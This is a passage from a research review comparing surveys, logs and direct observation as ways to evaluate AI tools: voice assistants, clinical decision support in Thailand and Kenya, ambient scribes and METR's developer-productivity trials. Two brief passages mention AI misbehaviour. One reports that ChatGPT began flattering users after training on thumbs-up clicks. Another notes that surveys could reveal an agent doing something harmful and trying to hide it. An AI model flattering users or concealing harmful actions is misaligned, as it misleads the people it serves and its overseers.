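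Rudaz and colleagues take the click to mean that she saw the "there you go" she had just said as a slip. She may simply have been annoyed with the machine, but her silence afterwards suggests that she had worked out the cause. In a survey she could have complained that it kept stopping, but before that fifth interruption she could hardly have said why. A developer with the audio could also have found the pattern in this case, since both her words and the cut-offs reached the system. No one can judge from eleven videos how common the pattern was.

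OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) confirms that advanced voice mode relied on silence to detect the end of a turn, so a pause or background noise could make it interrupt. GPT-Live, which took over as ChatGPT's main voice model in July 2026, can listen while it speaks. OpenAI reports that people strongly preferred it in paired conversations of five to ten minutes, and that it copes better with other people talking nearby. OpenAI doesn't say whether anyone else was in the room during those conversations.

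The newspaper reader's problem seems to be much smaller now. In *InteractionBench*, He, Xu and colleagues (2026) played short listener responses such as "ok" and "mhm" to several voice systems while they were answering. The responses disrupted half the answers from GPT-Realtime, an OpenAI model which they ran with silence-based turn detection, but only 1 in 30 from GPT-Live. The two systems weren't played exactly the same set of sounds, but the gap is wide enough that this probably matters little. All the speech was synthetic, in English and free of background noise. The test didn't cover settings like a card table, where some of the talk is for the assistant and some is about it.

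### Nine months with Alexa

Reeves and Porcheron wondered how long people would put up with such a clumsy assistant. One woman with Down syndrome, a genetic condition that causes intellectual disability, was still using hers after nine months. Senette (2026), in *Interacting with Alexa*, studied her use at home in Italy through Alexa's logs, audio recordings, dated field notes and some information from a caregiver. In most months, the woman had roughly 600 to 850 exchanges with Alexa, largely for music and most often in the early evening.

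She also had to repeat fewer commands after a failure, down from about 20 percent early on to fewer than 10 percent by the end. Senette attributes this to the woman adapting. That is probably part of the reason, but Amazon may also have improved its software over the same months, and one case isn't enough to separate the two effects.

The field notes explain failures that were only counted in the logs. At first the woman said "Alessa" instead of "Alexa", then apparently realised that this usually worked. She liked her music loud, and it sometimes drowned out her command to stop it. Commands about notifications failed especially often because she didn't use the word "notification". She could stop a song with the Italian word for "enough", but Alexa accepted no everyday substitute for "notification". She needed Alexa to accept her own words, much as the customer with the manual needed an index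 that used his. Someone reading only the logs might have blamed her pronunciation instead.

Alexa also gave her reminders, for example to take medicine or put on her glasses. The logs could show that a reminder had played, but only someone in the home could see what she did next. Senette reports that the woman carried out 1,280 of 1,350 prompted actions, including all 270 doses of medicine. When the caregiver reminded her, she had taken an estimated half of her medicine. The result is encouraging, but it compares an estimate from memory with a count made while someone was paying attention, and that attention may itself have helped.

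She came to call the device "my Alexa" and worried when relatives used it, because she thought they might change how it behaved. Everybody at the Kents' table, by contrast, assumed they could talk to the Echo, and they argued over whose turn it was. A survey that asked the woman only whether she liked Alexa would surely have got a positive answer and missed her worry about sharing it. Her caregiver might have mentioned the worry if asked.

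As she got used to Alexa, she also began to expect more from it. She would ask what was on television that evening and then why a certain programme wasn't listed, but Alexa didn't connect the second question to the first. Newer versions that use language models are supposed to keep track of such exchanges, but Senette notes that there is still little evidence on how well these versions serve people with Down syndrome.

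Because the study protects her identity, it reveals little about her or about how the researcher gained such long access to her home. It also had a single author, who collected the data, classified the exchanges and interpreted them. But the combination of methods showed that she wished Alexa good morning and good night and asked how it was doing, mainly when nobody else was there. An observer taking notes in her home would probably have missed this.

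## Diagnostic tools and AI assistants observed in clinics

When a voice assistant failed at home, it mostly affected the people using it. In a clinic, a nurse or doctor uses the tool, but a mistake may give the patient a wasted journey or the wrong medicine. Patients have the most at stake but often never see the screen, so user ratings leave them out.

Google met this problem in Thailand when it tested a system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye that can cause blindness if it isn't caught early. Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues reported in *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) that Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only 200 retinal specialists. Most patients lived 100 kilometres or more from the provincial hospitals where eye doctors worked. The government wanted to screen at least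 60 percent of people with diabetes, but clinics were reaching fewer than half.

Before clinics began using Google's AI system, nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist elsewhere, according to *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020). They emailed the pictures that looked normal in batches covering several weeks, then waited another week or two for the results. They sent worrying ones by instant message and usually heard back within days. The AI system could in principle grade a picture in less than 10 minutes.

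Over eight months, the researchers regularly visited 11 clinics in Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai provinces. They watched nurses screen patients' eyes and interviewed them about the work, while a separate study in the clinics measured the system's accuracy.

### From poor lighting to a second appointment

Nurses were photographing the eyes of dozens of patients an hour, often in poorly lit rooms, and some pictures came out blurred or with dark patches. Google had designed the system to reject pictures below a certain quality, because a blur might hide signs of disease. *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (MIT Technology Review, 2020) reports that the system rejected more than a fifth of the pictures. The share of patients affected may have been different, since each patient has two eyes to photograph.

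Under the study's original rules, a patient whose picture the system rejected had to see an eye specialist at another clinic on another day. That was hard for people who had no car or could not easily miss work. Nurses were frustrated, especially when they saw no sign of disease in the picture, and some spent time retaking or editing it.

Slow internet connections made the queue worse. Each picture took 60 to 90 seconds to upload, according to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*. One nurse said patients who had arrived at 6 a.m. complained about the delay, because the clinic saw only 10 people in its first two hours.

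The system refused unclear pictures, and patients without a result were referred. Both rules were cautious, but together they could send someone on a long journey because the lighting had made a picture unclear. Beede (2020) explains in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* that the team changed the referral rule after seeing this. An eye specialist would first review the refused picture alongside the patient's records and decide whether the trip was necessary. The team later held workshops in which nurses and specialists at future sites worked out how to fit the system into their routines.

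The nurses also saw advantages in the system. Several were tired of doctors dismissing their readings of the pictures and hoped a matching result from the AI would back them up. "They don't believe us," one told Beede and colleagues. A questionnaire limited to speed and accuracy would not have recorded this hope.

### Why the accuracy test missed the problem

In the 2019 test, on about 25,000 pictures from Thailand's screening programme, the system caught 97 percent of the cases that needed referral, while the programme's own graders caught 74 percent. The system raised slightly more false alarms than the graders did. But Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues scored only pictures that both the system and the human grader considered clear enough to grade. They excluded 4,595 of 29,943 pictures, about 15 percent, and acknowledged that this may have made the system look better.

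The test did contain a warning about unclear pictures, but it could not show how a refusal would affect a patient. The pictures came from completed screenings, so no patients were waiting for an upload or wondering how to get to the hospital.

The test also suggests that the frustrated nurses may sometimes have been wrong. When the system and a human grader disagreed about whether a picture was clear enough, a panel of specialists who checked a sample agreed with the system 71 percent of the time. Observers can see that a nurse thinks a refusal is silly, but they can't tell by watching whether the blur is hiding disease.

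A good survey of the nurses could have uncovered much of this. They knew that the system was refusing pictures, that the internet was slow and that patients were unhappy about the extra trip. Asking them "What happens to the patient when the system gives no result?" would have revealed most of it, and the system's records could have supplied the refusal rate. But a nurse who works in one room is unlikely to notice that lighting varies between clinics and might just blame the software, whereas the researchers could compare 11 clinics. They were also there early enough to change the referral rule during the study. A questionnaire at the end would have come too late for that.

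A later study of that system in the Thai screening programme, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, found it about as accurate as retinal specialists in actual use, though the researchers still warned that clinics' surroundings and routines had to be taken into account. The newer assistants in clinics use language models, which can comment on almost any complaint a patient brings in, so it is harder to predict what kinds of mistakes they will make.

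### A button that clinicians liked

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship, see most patients. In February 2024 the company added a tool called AI Consult to its medical records system. When a clinician pressed a button, the tool sent the visit notes, without the patient's identity, to an OpenAI language model and returned advice.

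*Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) reports that clinicians rated 31 percent of an AI tool's responses over eight months, and 99.5 percent of those ratings were thumbs-up. Yet clinicians used the tool in only 22 percent of visits over the period, although the monthly figure rose from 4 to 47 percent.

The researchers observed work in the clinics, interviewed staff and went through the steps of a consultation with seven of them. Clinicians first judged whether a case looked familiar, and if it did, they might not press the button to request advice. They can't rate advice they never requested, and they may need it most when a case wrongly looks simple. Obong’o and colleagues therefore recommended considering tools that offer advice without being asked.

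A review of the records was less favorable to the tool than the ratings were. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports on a physician panel's review of 1,469 visits in which clinicians had asked for the tool's most detailed advice. In 62 percent, the clinicians did not change their notes afterwards. The advice helped them reduce or remove a risk in 118 visits, but the panel found potentially harmful recommendations in 115, and clinicians adopted 67 of these fully or in part. Follow-up reviews found that no patient was harmed as a result.

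Leaving the notes unchanged can be sensible if the advice confirms the plan. Adopting harmful advice is a clearer case of over-reliance, but ratings detect it poorly because a clinician who follows bad advice presumably thinks it is good. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) report in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* that Penda's own staff had earlier scored 99 of the tool's responses and judged none harmful. The difference between 0 in 99 and 115 in 1,469 is too large to attribute to chance, so the two groups of reviewers probably applied different standards or looked at different kinds of advice.

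### Warnings left in red

Penda rebuilt the tool in January 2025 so that clinicians no longer had to press a button to use it. Whenever a clinician finished a field such as the diagnosis or the medicines, GPT-4o checked the notes in the background. A green tick meant no concerns, and a yellow bell offered advice that the clinician could open or ignore. A red warning popped up, and the clinician had to acknowledge it before continuing but did not have to follow it.

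Penda and OpenAI tested the new version by randomly giving it to half the clinicians in each of 15 clinics and comparing nearly 40,000 visits between January and April 2025. Independent physicians then read the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. In visits from the main seven weeks, they found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors in the group that had it. The published figures imply that diagnostic errors occurred in roughly 29 percent of visits with the tool and 35 percent without it, and treatment errors in about 49 percent with it and 57 percent without it.

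These reductions are useful, but they only cover errors visible in the notes. Clinicians with the tool also wrote longer notes. If they had always told patients when to come back and were now writing it down, the physicians reviewing the notes would have counted an improvement even though patients' care hadn't changed. An observer in the consulting room could have checked whether this was happening. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis. Pairs of physicians who read the same notes often disagreed about whether there was an error.

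The team also tracked how many visits ended with a red warning unresolved, which it called "left in red". The software checked the other group's notes too, without showing them warnings, so the team could count the warnings those clinicians would have received. At first the figure was 35 to 40 percent in both groups, so showing clinicians the warnings was making almost no difference.

The reason wasn't clear from the figure alone. Clinicians might have missed a warning, closed it unread, or read it and disagreed. Penda sent people to shadow clinicians at every clinic, and they noticed that the system was slow, a problem that hadn't shown up in testing before the launch. With so many clinicians using it at once, its advice often arrived too late to be useful. Timing mattered because, as earlier tests had shown, clinicians found it awkward to take back a plan they had already explained to the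 patient.

Engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds. The team also learned that some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect medicine, so it coached them to write during the visit. Experienced colleagues in each clinic encouraged others to use the tool, and managers sent clinicians their own left-in-red rates and their rank among peers. Many were surprised by their rank, so a survey asking how they compared with colleagues would probably have been unreliable.

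The share of visits left in red then fell to 20 percent among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40 percent among the others. Because the faster software and the coaching came so close together, nobody can say how much each contributed. Staff may also learn to word their notes to avoid a red result once managers track the number. But the number reflected more than wording, since physicians found diagnostic errors in 46 percent of visits where the last check of the diagnosis was red and in 21 percent where it was green.

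Early in the rollout, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after a visit in which the software had issued several red warnings, including advice to give oxygen. Warnings did not yet appear reliably, and the system was not yet recording whether clinicians acknowledged them. Penda's reviewers could establish what the software had produced but not whether the clinician saw it.

### What clinicians and patients reported

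At the end of the study, 36 of the 57 clinicians with the tool answered an anonymous survey. All 36 said the tool improved the quality of their care, and 75 percent said the improvement was substantial. Clinicians who disliked the tool may have been less likely to answer. During the study, clinicians also rated about one in eight of the tool's responses, and 94.5 percent of those ratings were thumbs-up.

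None of this would have revealed that clinicians had initially been leaving so many warnings unresolved. The written comments were more informative. One clinician asked for more speed, and another complained of getting a red warning for prescribing an injection even after noting that the patient was vomiting everything. A survey in the first month could therefore have revealed the slowness too, if it had included a question about it. Penda was already running online surveys and group discussions at the time. Korom and colleagues say that these revealed badly chosen warnings, while the shadowing revealed the delay.

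Patients' behaviour was an even worse guide to quality. Of those who received medicines that a physician judged inappropriate, 7.9 percent sought care elsewhere afterwards, compared with 12.3 percent of those who received only appropriate ones. Korom and colleagues suggest that people were content when they felt they had got the medicine they needed, whether or not they were right. Similarly, ChatGPT began to flatter users after OpenAI trained it on their thumbs-up clicks.

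A later, larger trial in the same clinics tested whether patients benefited. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) compared patients whose clinicians had the tool with patients whose clinicians did not, 9,347 in all. Treatment failed within two weeks for 2.2 percent of patients with the tool and 2.0 percent without it. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the estimate favoured the tool, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. A panel judged the diagnoses and treatment plans to be better with the tool, though patients in both groups were equally satisfied.

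Penda added no new incentives to follow the advice during this trial. Reviewers looked at 1,000 red warnings and considered the advice mostly or entirely safe in 92 percent of cases. Clinicians followed it fully in 19.5 percent, partly in 57.3 percent and not at all in 23.2 percent. The reviewers thought that 716 of these 1,000 decisions were unjustified. They worked from records, though, and may have missed unrecorded reasons that an observer could have asked the clinician about, such as a patient being unable to afford a test.

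In NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, described a baby with a fever and a stuffy nose. A yellow warning prompted her to check his heart, and she heard a murmur that led to the diagnosis of a heart defect. She values the tool but finds its recommendations helpful only about half the time. This is only one clinician's estimate, but it suggests that a thumbs-up rate above 90 percent doesn't mean more than 90 percent of the advice is useful. Clinicians choose which responses to rate, and may click thumbs-up for advice that is correct but adds nothing.

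### Timing doctors who use AI to take notes

AI note-taking tools, often called ambient scribes, listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's notes. In the pilot described in *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology to Assist With Documentation Burden* (2025), clinicians got consent from everyone in the room, then started recording on a mobile device. A draft was usually ready to review less than a minute after they stopped.

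Clinicians tend to report that these tools save time. *AI Scribe in Specialized Rehabilitation* (2026) surveyed physicians and psychologists. Of those surveyed, 81 percent agreed at least slightly that the scribe had reduced the time they spent on a patient's notes, and 66 percent reported less fatigue. The researchers did not time anyone, and they note that studies measuring documentation time have found conflicting results. People may notice that they type less but overlook the minutes they spend correcting drafts. Reduced fatigue is a benefit even if the scribe saves no time, and a survey is a reasonable way to measure it.

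Direct observation can show whether a tool saves time. *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* (2026) observed nine clinicians in 169 consultations, 78 with a scribe and 91 without. Each clinician worked both ways in matched sessions, so differences in speed between clinicians could not be mistaken for an effect of the tool. About half began with the scribe, which reduced the chance that getting used to the observer would favour one condition. But the clinicians had been in practice for an average of 21 years and used instructions they had already set up for the tool. A newly qualified doctor might take longer to check a draft, or might not check it at all.

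Checking whether the notes are right, and not just how long they take, would require someone to compare the draft with what happened in the room, including anything nobody said aloud. If a doctor presses a swollen ankle without commenting on it, a tool that works only from audio has nothing to record. An observer could also see whether the doctor read the draft before signing it. A doctor who signs without reading may still be very satisfied with the time saved.

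Video would capture these details best, but patients may be undressed or discussing something they have told nobody else. Interviews are much easier to arrange, and *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe* (2026) relied on them to evaluate a scribe across two English counties. The interviews could reveal what people thought of the tool, but not what it left out without anyone noticing.

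### Who agrees to be watched

All these studies depended on consent, and people who refuse may differ from those who agree. Google's researchers observed only patients who had accepted observation and medical supervision. At Penda, the 2025 study excluded about 22 percent of otherwise eligible visits because the patient had not agreed to the company's general consent form. In the later trial, only 3 percent of eligible patients declined. Refusals could matter more in studies of scribes, since the patients who don't want to be recorded may be the ones whose conversations would change most if they were.

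Clinicians also knew that someone was watching, and at Penda the observers came from their employer. With a colleague beside them, they may well have read warnings they would normally have closed, so shadowing probably understated how often people ignored warnings. The observer effect is a smaller concern for findings about equipment than for those about diligence, because shadowing could not have made the software slow and Google's researchers did not cause the poor lighting in Thailand.

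The small number of sites also limits the conclusions. Google's team visited 11 clinics in two provinces. Penda is a single company with unusually good digital records, and Korom and colleagues describe the shadowing in one paragraph, without saying how many clinicians it involved or how long it lasted. The shadowing was enough to establish that the warnings were arriving late and needed fixing, but it can't be used to estimate how many clinicians would have ignored them if they had arrived on time.

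## Software developers: estimates, recorded time and direct observation

Programming tasks differ so much that it is hard to tell whether an AI tool saves time on them. But developers can list their tasks in advance, and a researcher can choose at random which ones they do with AI. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran such a trial in 2025 and also asked the developers how much time they thought AI was saving them.

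### A coin flip for each task

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. The developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The projects were large, averaging 1.1 million lines of code, and had strict standards for accepting changes.

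Each developer listed real tasks their project needed, such as bug fixes or new features, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each task to one of two conditions, nearly always by a simulated coin flip. Developers could use any AI tools they liked, or none, on 136 tasks, and could not use generative AI on the other 110. When they used AI, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. METR paid them $150 an hour.

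Random assignment mattered because developers use AI more for some tasks than for others, so simply comparing tasks done with and without it would partly measure differences between the tasks. Defining the tasks in advance also helped, because AI can make code longer or lead people to split one task into several, which raises the number of lines or finished tasks even if nobody gets more done.

Before starting, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they estimated that it had cut it by 20 percent. Their tasks actually took 19 percent longer when they could use AI. METR (2026) gives a confidence interval of 2 to 39 percent, so the slowdown may have been slight. Outside experts' predictions were further off than the developers', with economists expecting a saving of 39 percent and machine learning specialists 38 percent.

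The 19 percent figure includes an adjustment for difficulty. On a simple comparison of averages, tasks took 34 percent longer with AI, but chance had put slightly harder tasks in that group. Developers had forecast that those tasks would take 116 minutes without AI, compared with 106 minutes for the others. The researchers therefore fitted this equation:

log(time) = α + β × AI + δ × log(forecast time without AI) + error

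Here "AI" is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not, so β measures the effect of being able to use AI on tasks with the same forecast. The percentage change in time is e^β − 1. A 19 percent increase corresponds to a β of about 0.17.

### Two self-reports that disagreed

The developers themselves supplied both the task times and the 20 percent estimate. After each task, they reported how long they had actively worked on it before and after a colleague reviewed the code. The 20 percent estimate came from one exit survey question about AI's effect on all their tasks together. For example, they answered 2 if AI had made them twice as fast and 0.5 if it had made them half as fast.

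A developer can report that a job took 80 minutes just by keeping track of the time. Judging how AI affected that time also requires knowing how long the same job would have taken without it, and nobody did the same job twice. The developers therefore had to infer an answer, as Ericsson and Simon would have predicted. Even if they had checked their own time records, each developer would have had only about 15 tasks of very different sizes to compare.

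It isn't clear what the developers based their inference on. One said that working with AI "felt like less effort", and 69 percent of the developers kept using Cursor after the study, so some may have thought the work went faster because it felt easier. But another noticed no difference in effort. If AI does make the work easier, a developer could reasonably prefer it and still be wrong about how long the work took.

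The developers were better at comparing tasks than at judging whether AI saved them time overall, which they got wrong. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at about 0.6. AI didn't slow them down on tasks where they had expected it to save at least a third of the time, and it slowed them down most where they had expected the smallest savings. These subgroups are small, but the results suggest that a survey could have identified which tasks suited AI best.

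### What 143 hours of recordings added

The developers also recorded their screens. Paid labellers who knew how to program labelled 128 of the recordings, 143 hours in all, with activities such as writing code, testing it, prompting the AI and waiting for it. The timing of the labels was accurate to within about ten seconds. Becker and colleagues then discarded recordings that were badly broken, showed cheating, or differed in length from the reported time by more than 20 percent, which left 74 recordings totalling 84 hours.

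The researchers used the recordings partly to check the reported times. The slowdown was 25 percent based on the length of the recordings and 24 percent based on the developers' own figures for the same tasks. This match is weaker evidence if the researchers had already removed recordings that disagreed with the reported times. Still, the comparison gives no sign that developers were exaggerating their hours on AI tasks in particular.

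The recordings also showed whether developers had followed the rules. In 3 of 54 recordings of tasks where AI was not allowed, the developer used it, at least once apparently by accident. The researchers had already excluded one developer for widespread cheating. A questionnaire would be a poor way to detect this, since developers who admitted it could lose their pay of $150 an hour.

The labels also showed that when developers could use AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up. They spent about 9 percent of their time reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output, about 4 percent waiting for it, and some time writing prompts. They were also idle somewhat more. If a task takes 19 percent longer, the extra time is about 16 percent of the new total. Reviewing and waiting took up only about 13 percent, so they cannot account for the whole slowdown. Prompting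 and idleness probably account for much of the rest.

"Idle" meant only that nothing was happening on the screen. One developer said he spent time on Twitter while the AI worked, but another might have been thinking about the problem. Someone shadowing them could have told the difference. The breakdown may also be unrepresentative because the labellers took the shorter recordings first, and many developers didn't record small changes after a review.

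Becker and colleagues had to combine the recordings with interviews and other records to explain the slowdown. They considered 21 possible factors and found evidence for five: the developers were too optimistic about AI, they already knew their code very well, the projects were large and complex, the AI was unreliable, and it lacked knowledge that nobody had written down. Developers accepted fewer than 44 percent of Cursor's suggestions. One said he had "wasted at least an hour" trying to solve a problem with AI before he undid the changes and did the work himself.

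An interview was the best source of the unwritten knowledge. One developer explained that a particular line handled an odd case of backwards compatibility, and that the AI lacked the context to keep it. A recording could show a developer restoring that line, but probably not why it mattered.

Knowing about the experiment may have changed how the developers worked, and several said it had sometimes led them to use AI more than was productive. The researchers found no clear difference in slowdown between those who used AI normally and those who used it as much as possible, but the groups were small and based on self-reports. METR watched some recordings during the study and emailed developers tips on using Cursor. The tips probably helped developers on the AI tasks, if they had any effect.

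### A result about early-2025 tools

Most of the work took place in February and March 2025, and AI systems have become much more capable since. Becker and colleagues warned that their result might not hold for newer tools, less experienced developers or smaller projects. The slowdown should therefore not be read as a current estimate. The mismatch between the two self-reports will probably last longer, because better AI doesn't make it easier for people to know how long a job would have taken without it.

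Records of output would not have exposed the mismatch. In the trial, developers wrote 47 percent more lines of code per hour of expected task time when they could use AI. That difference could be due to chance, but an analyst who counted lines would have been inclined to agree with the developers. *Evolving with AI* (2026) has the same weakness, because it compares survey answers with how much people typed, and people can type more without finishing sooner. In its survey, 82.3 percent of respondents reported that AI tools had increased their productivity, which is consistent with logs in which the number of characters typed grew faster for AI users than for non-users.

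Larger studies of later tools do find gains. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) used records of code changes, task lists and calendars to compare 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Both assistants and agents, which can carry out a series of steps on their own, increased coding productivity. But after firms adopted agents, code reviews took longer and more changes needed revision, so much of the gain did not reach the finished software. METR's trial would not have recorded the extra review time, because it counted only the time of the developer doing the task. Someone shadowing that developer could also miss it, unless they also observed the colleague who reviewed the code.

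### The second experiment, and people who wouldn't work without AI

In August 2025 METR began a larger version of the trial with newer tools. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. In the raw results, tasks took returning developers an estimated 18 percent less time with AI, with an interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. For new developers the estimate was 4 percent less, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more.

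In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) called these figures an unreliable signal. More developers were refusing to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably increased refusals.

Of the developers who did take part, 30 to 50 percent told METR in a survey that they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI but 20 by hand. Another said "my head's going to explode" at the thought of doing too much without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. The experiment was therefore missing many of the people and tasks that AI was likely to help most, which would make the measured speed-up too small.

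A reanalysis of the data supports this explanation. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a speed-up of 6 percent overall and 12 percent on tasks where developers had predicted a substantial saving. AI would probably have helped even more on the tasks developers chose not to submit, but nobody can calculate that effect because the data don't include those tasks.

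Time had also become harder to measure. Some developers started an agent on one task and did unrelated work until it finished, so they struggled to say how long either task had taken. Others told METR that with AI they chose different kinds of work, or did a different amount of testing and documentation for the same task. A task finished in less time might therefore have produced better or worse software.

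Partly from conversations with participants, METR concluded that AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but that its data were only very weak evidence of how much. Recorded times in the first trial had shown a mistake in the developers' self-reports, but METR needed self-reports to find a problem with the second experiment, because it could not have seen that problem in the times alone.

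### Asking 349 technical workers

METR later surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and published the results in May. The respondents included software engineers, researchers, academics, students, founders and managers. METR asked about value as well as speed, because AI can make people faster at things that hardly matter. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive data display in an afternoon that the project didn't need.

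The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When asked about the value of their work, respondents gave median estimates of 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how METR worded the question. In one version, METR asked how many copies of the respondent, with the same skills but no AI, a team would have to hire as a replacement. In response to another version, respondents estimated 1.3 times for March 2025, 2 times for March 2026 and 2.5 times for March 2027. The 2025 figure doesn't directly contradict METR's trial from that spring, since the people were different and the survey question was about value. Respondents also made the 2025 estimate a year later.

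METR gave several reasons to doubt the answers. Its own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial and corrected their estimates accordingly. They may have overcorrected, or AI may have helped less with their work. Answers to two of the value questions should have roughly matched but didn't.

The researchers also looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. They found public work by two of them and were confident that both had overstated the gain. Two other claims seemed doubtful given what agents could do. One person seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, though METR thought this was better described as more output than as more value. The researchers had too little information to judge the remaining two.

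The sample was another problem. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed replied, although its staff and their contacts were much more likely to reply. People with strong views about AI may have been more willing to fill in a long questionnaire.

How much such surveys exaggerate is still uncertain. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review, found a gap of about 70 percentage points between the highest self-reported or vendor-reported gains and the lowest independently measured effects. Some of that gap may reflect better tools rather than exaggeration. METR points out that most of the relevant experiments date from 2024 or earlier, while most of the surveys came later. It knew of only one study, its own 2025 trial, that had compared a survey with a field experiment on the same people and the same measure.

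METR nevertheless wants AI companies to run more surveys. Surveys are cheap, can reach many kinds of workers, and are easy to run inside a company that would not let outsiders watch its engineers. They can also cover things that an experiment on task times would miss, such as whether an agent has done something harmful and tried to hide it. METR suggests asking managers or productivity researchers about the value of employees' work, because their answers may be less biased than the employees' own.

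In answer to a hypothetical question, the median respondent said they would give up 29 percent of their salary to keep AI for a month, but METR considers this weak evidence. For a future survey, it also proposes asking people what they would accept in return for losing access, then actually removing access for some of them, with a known probability. People might then think harder about their answers.

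### Watching 13 developers and surveying 99

METR's surveys were mostly about how much AI helped. In *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025) asked how developers work with coding agents, and in particular whether experienced developers "vibe code", or trust the AI to write a program without carefully reviewing the result.

The researchers watched 13 developers over Zoom for 45 minutes each, then interviewed each one for half an hour. The developers used their normal tools on a task they had chosen, from work or a personal project, and thought aloud while they worked. The researchers also surveyed 99 other developers, whom they found through AI-related software projects. Everyone in both groups had at least three years of professional experience. The study took place between August and October 2025.

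The table compares the main results. Counts in the first column are of things people did or said during a session, while the survey counts come mostly from open-ended answers.

| Subject | 13 watched and interviewed | 99 surveyed |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts need clear context and explicit instructions | 12 | 43 |
| Using agents well depends on one's own expertise | 11 | 65 |
| Agents speed up development | 9 | 35 |
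| Qualities such as correctness and readability still matter | 6 | 67 |
| Used several agents | 4 | 31 |
| Amount of work given to the agent at once | Median of 1.8 steps per prompt | Not measured |
| Checking the agent's code | Nine reviewed every change | Respondents reported modifying the code about half the time |
| Which tasks suit agents | Scattered examples | 59 kinds of task, each mentioned in at least five responses |

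The two methods broadly agreed on the first five subjects. The percentages can't be compared directly, because someone who didn't mention clear instructions in a survey answer may still think they matter. Both groups also enjoyed working with agents. Survey respondents rated their enjoyment 5.1 out of 6 on average, but the researchers had deliberately recruited people likely to be enthusiastic about AI.

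The observations showed more precisely what "control" meant. Two developers had plans of 70 steps or more, but neither let the agent carry out more than six steps at once. How closely developers checked the code also seemed to depend on how well they knew the subject. The nine who reviewed every change were working within their expertise, though the paper is inconsistent about one of them. Three others, working on unfamiliar tasks, didn't always read the code, but they watched the agent's decisions and tested what the program did.

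That last finding matters for over-reliance, because people read less of the code where they were least able to spot a mistake. They were still sceptical, and two stopped the agent from installing software they didn't want. Huang and colleagues did not test the finished programs for errors, so the sessions cannot show whether this checking was good enough.

A better survey could have collected some of this information. METR's exit survey asked developers how they read AI-generated code, and 75 percent said they read every line. Logs of coding-agent sessions would contain the prompts and the number of steps in each. Observation was most useful for showing who read a change before accepting it, which a log would not record, as with the contract summary.

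The survey covered far more kinds of work than researchers could observe in under ten hours. Respondents considered agents suitable for repetitive tasks by 26 to 0, and for following well-defined plans by 28 to 2. For work that needed knowledge of the business, 2 considered them suitable and 15 unsuitable. Respondents were more divided over high-level planning, which 13 considered suitable for agents and 23 unsuitable. These answers are opinions about where agents succeed, and the tools have improved since, but researchers could use the answers to choose which tasks to observe next. One respondent on disability wrote that agents had made it possible to code again. The 13 people observed could easily have included no one with that experience.

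Being watched probably encouraged the behaviour Huang and colleagues reported. A developer who is explaining every step to a researcher can't easily accept a page of code unread or leave the agent alone for an hour. The survey avoids this effect, but professionals may like to describe themselves as in control. Both biases would make developers seem more in control than they are, so the agreement between the two methods is weaker support than it first appears.

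The short sessions may also have hidden some less focused habits. In METR's second experiment, which began at about the same time, some developers left an agent running while they did something else. Developers would be unlikely to do that in a 45-minute demonstration, but a researcher shadowing them for a day might see it several times.

The observers also collected some self-reports. One participant said that agents had helped him finish a migration in three days that would otherwise have taken about two weeks, and that he didn't think anyone had found a bug since. He may be right, but his claim has the same weakness as the estimates in METR's exit survey, even though he made it to someone who had just watched him work.

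### What developers asked, did and could explain

A developer can supervise an agent closely and still not understand what it has built. In *Beyond the Prompt*, Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen (2026) looked for this problem by comparing ten experienced developers' prompts and screen recordings with the explanations they gave afterwards. Each developer spent up to two hours and 15 minutes using GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 to add features to an unfamiliar application for organising golf competitions.

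The researchers ran 136 automatic tests on the features. After each task, and when time ran out, they asked the developers to explain how they had worked and how their solution functioned. Three language models graded the answers, using each developer's code and a set of guidelines that the researchers had refined. The maximum combined score for the first two tasks was 14 points.

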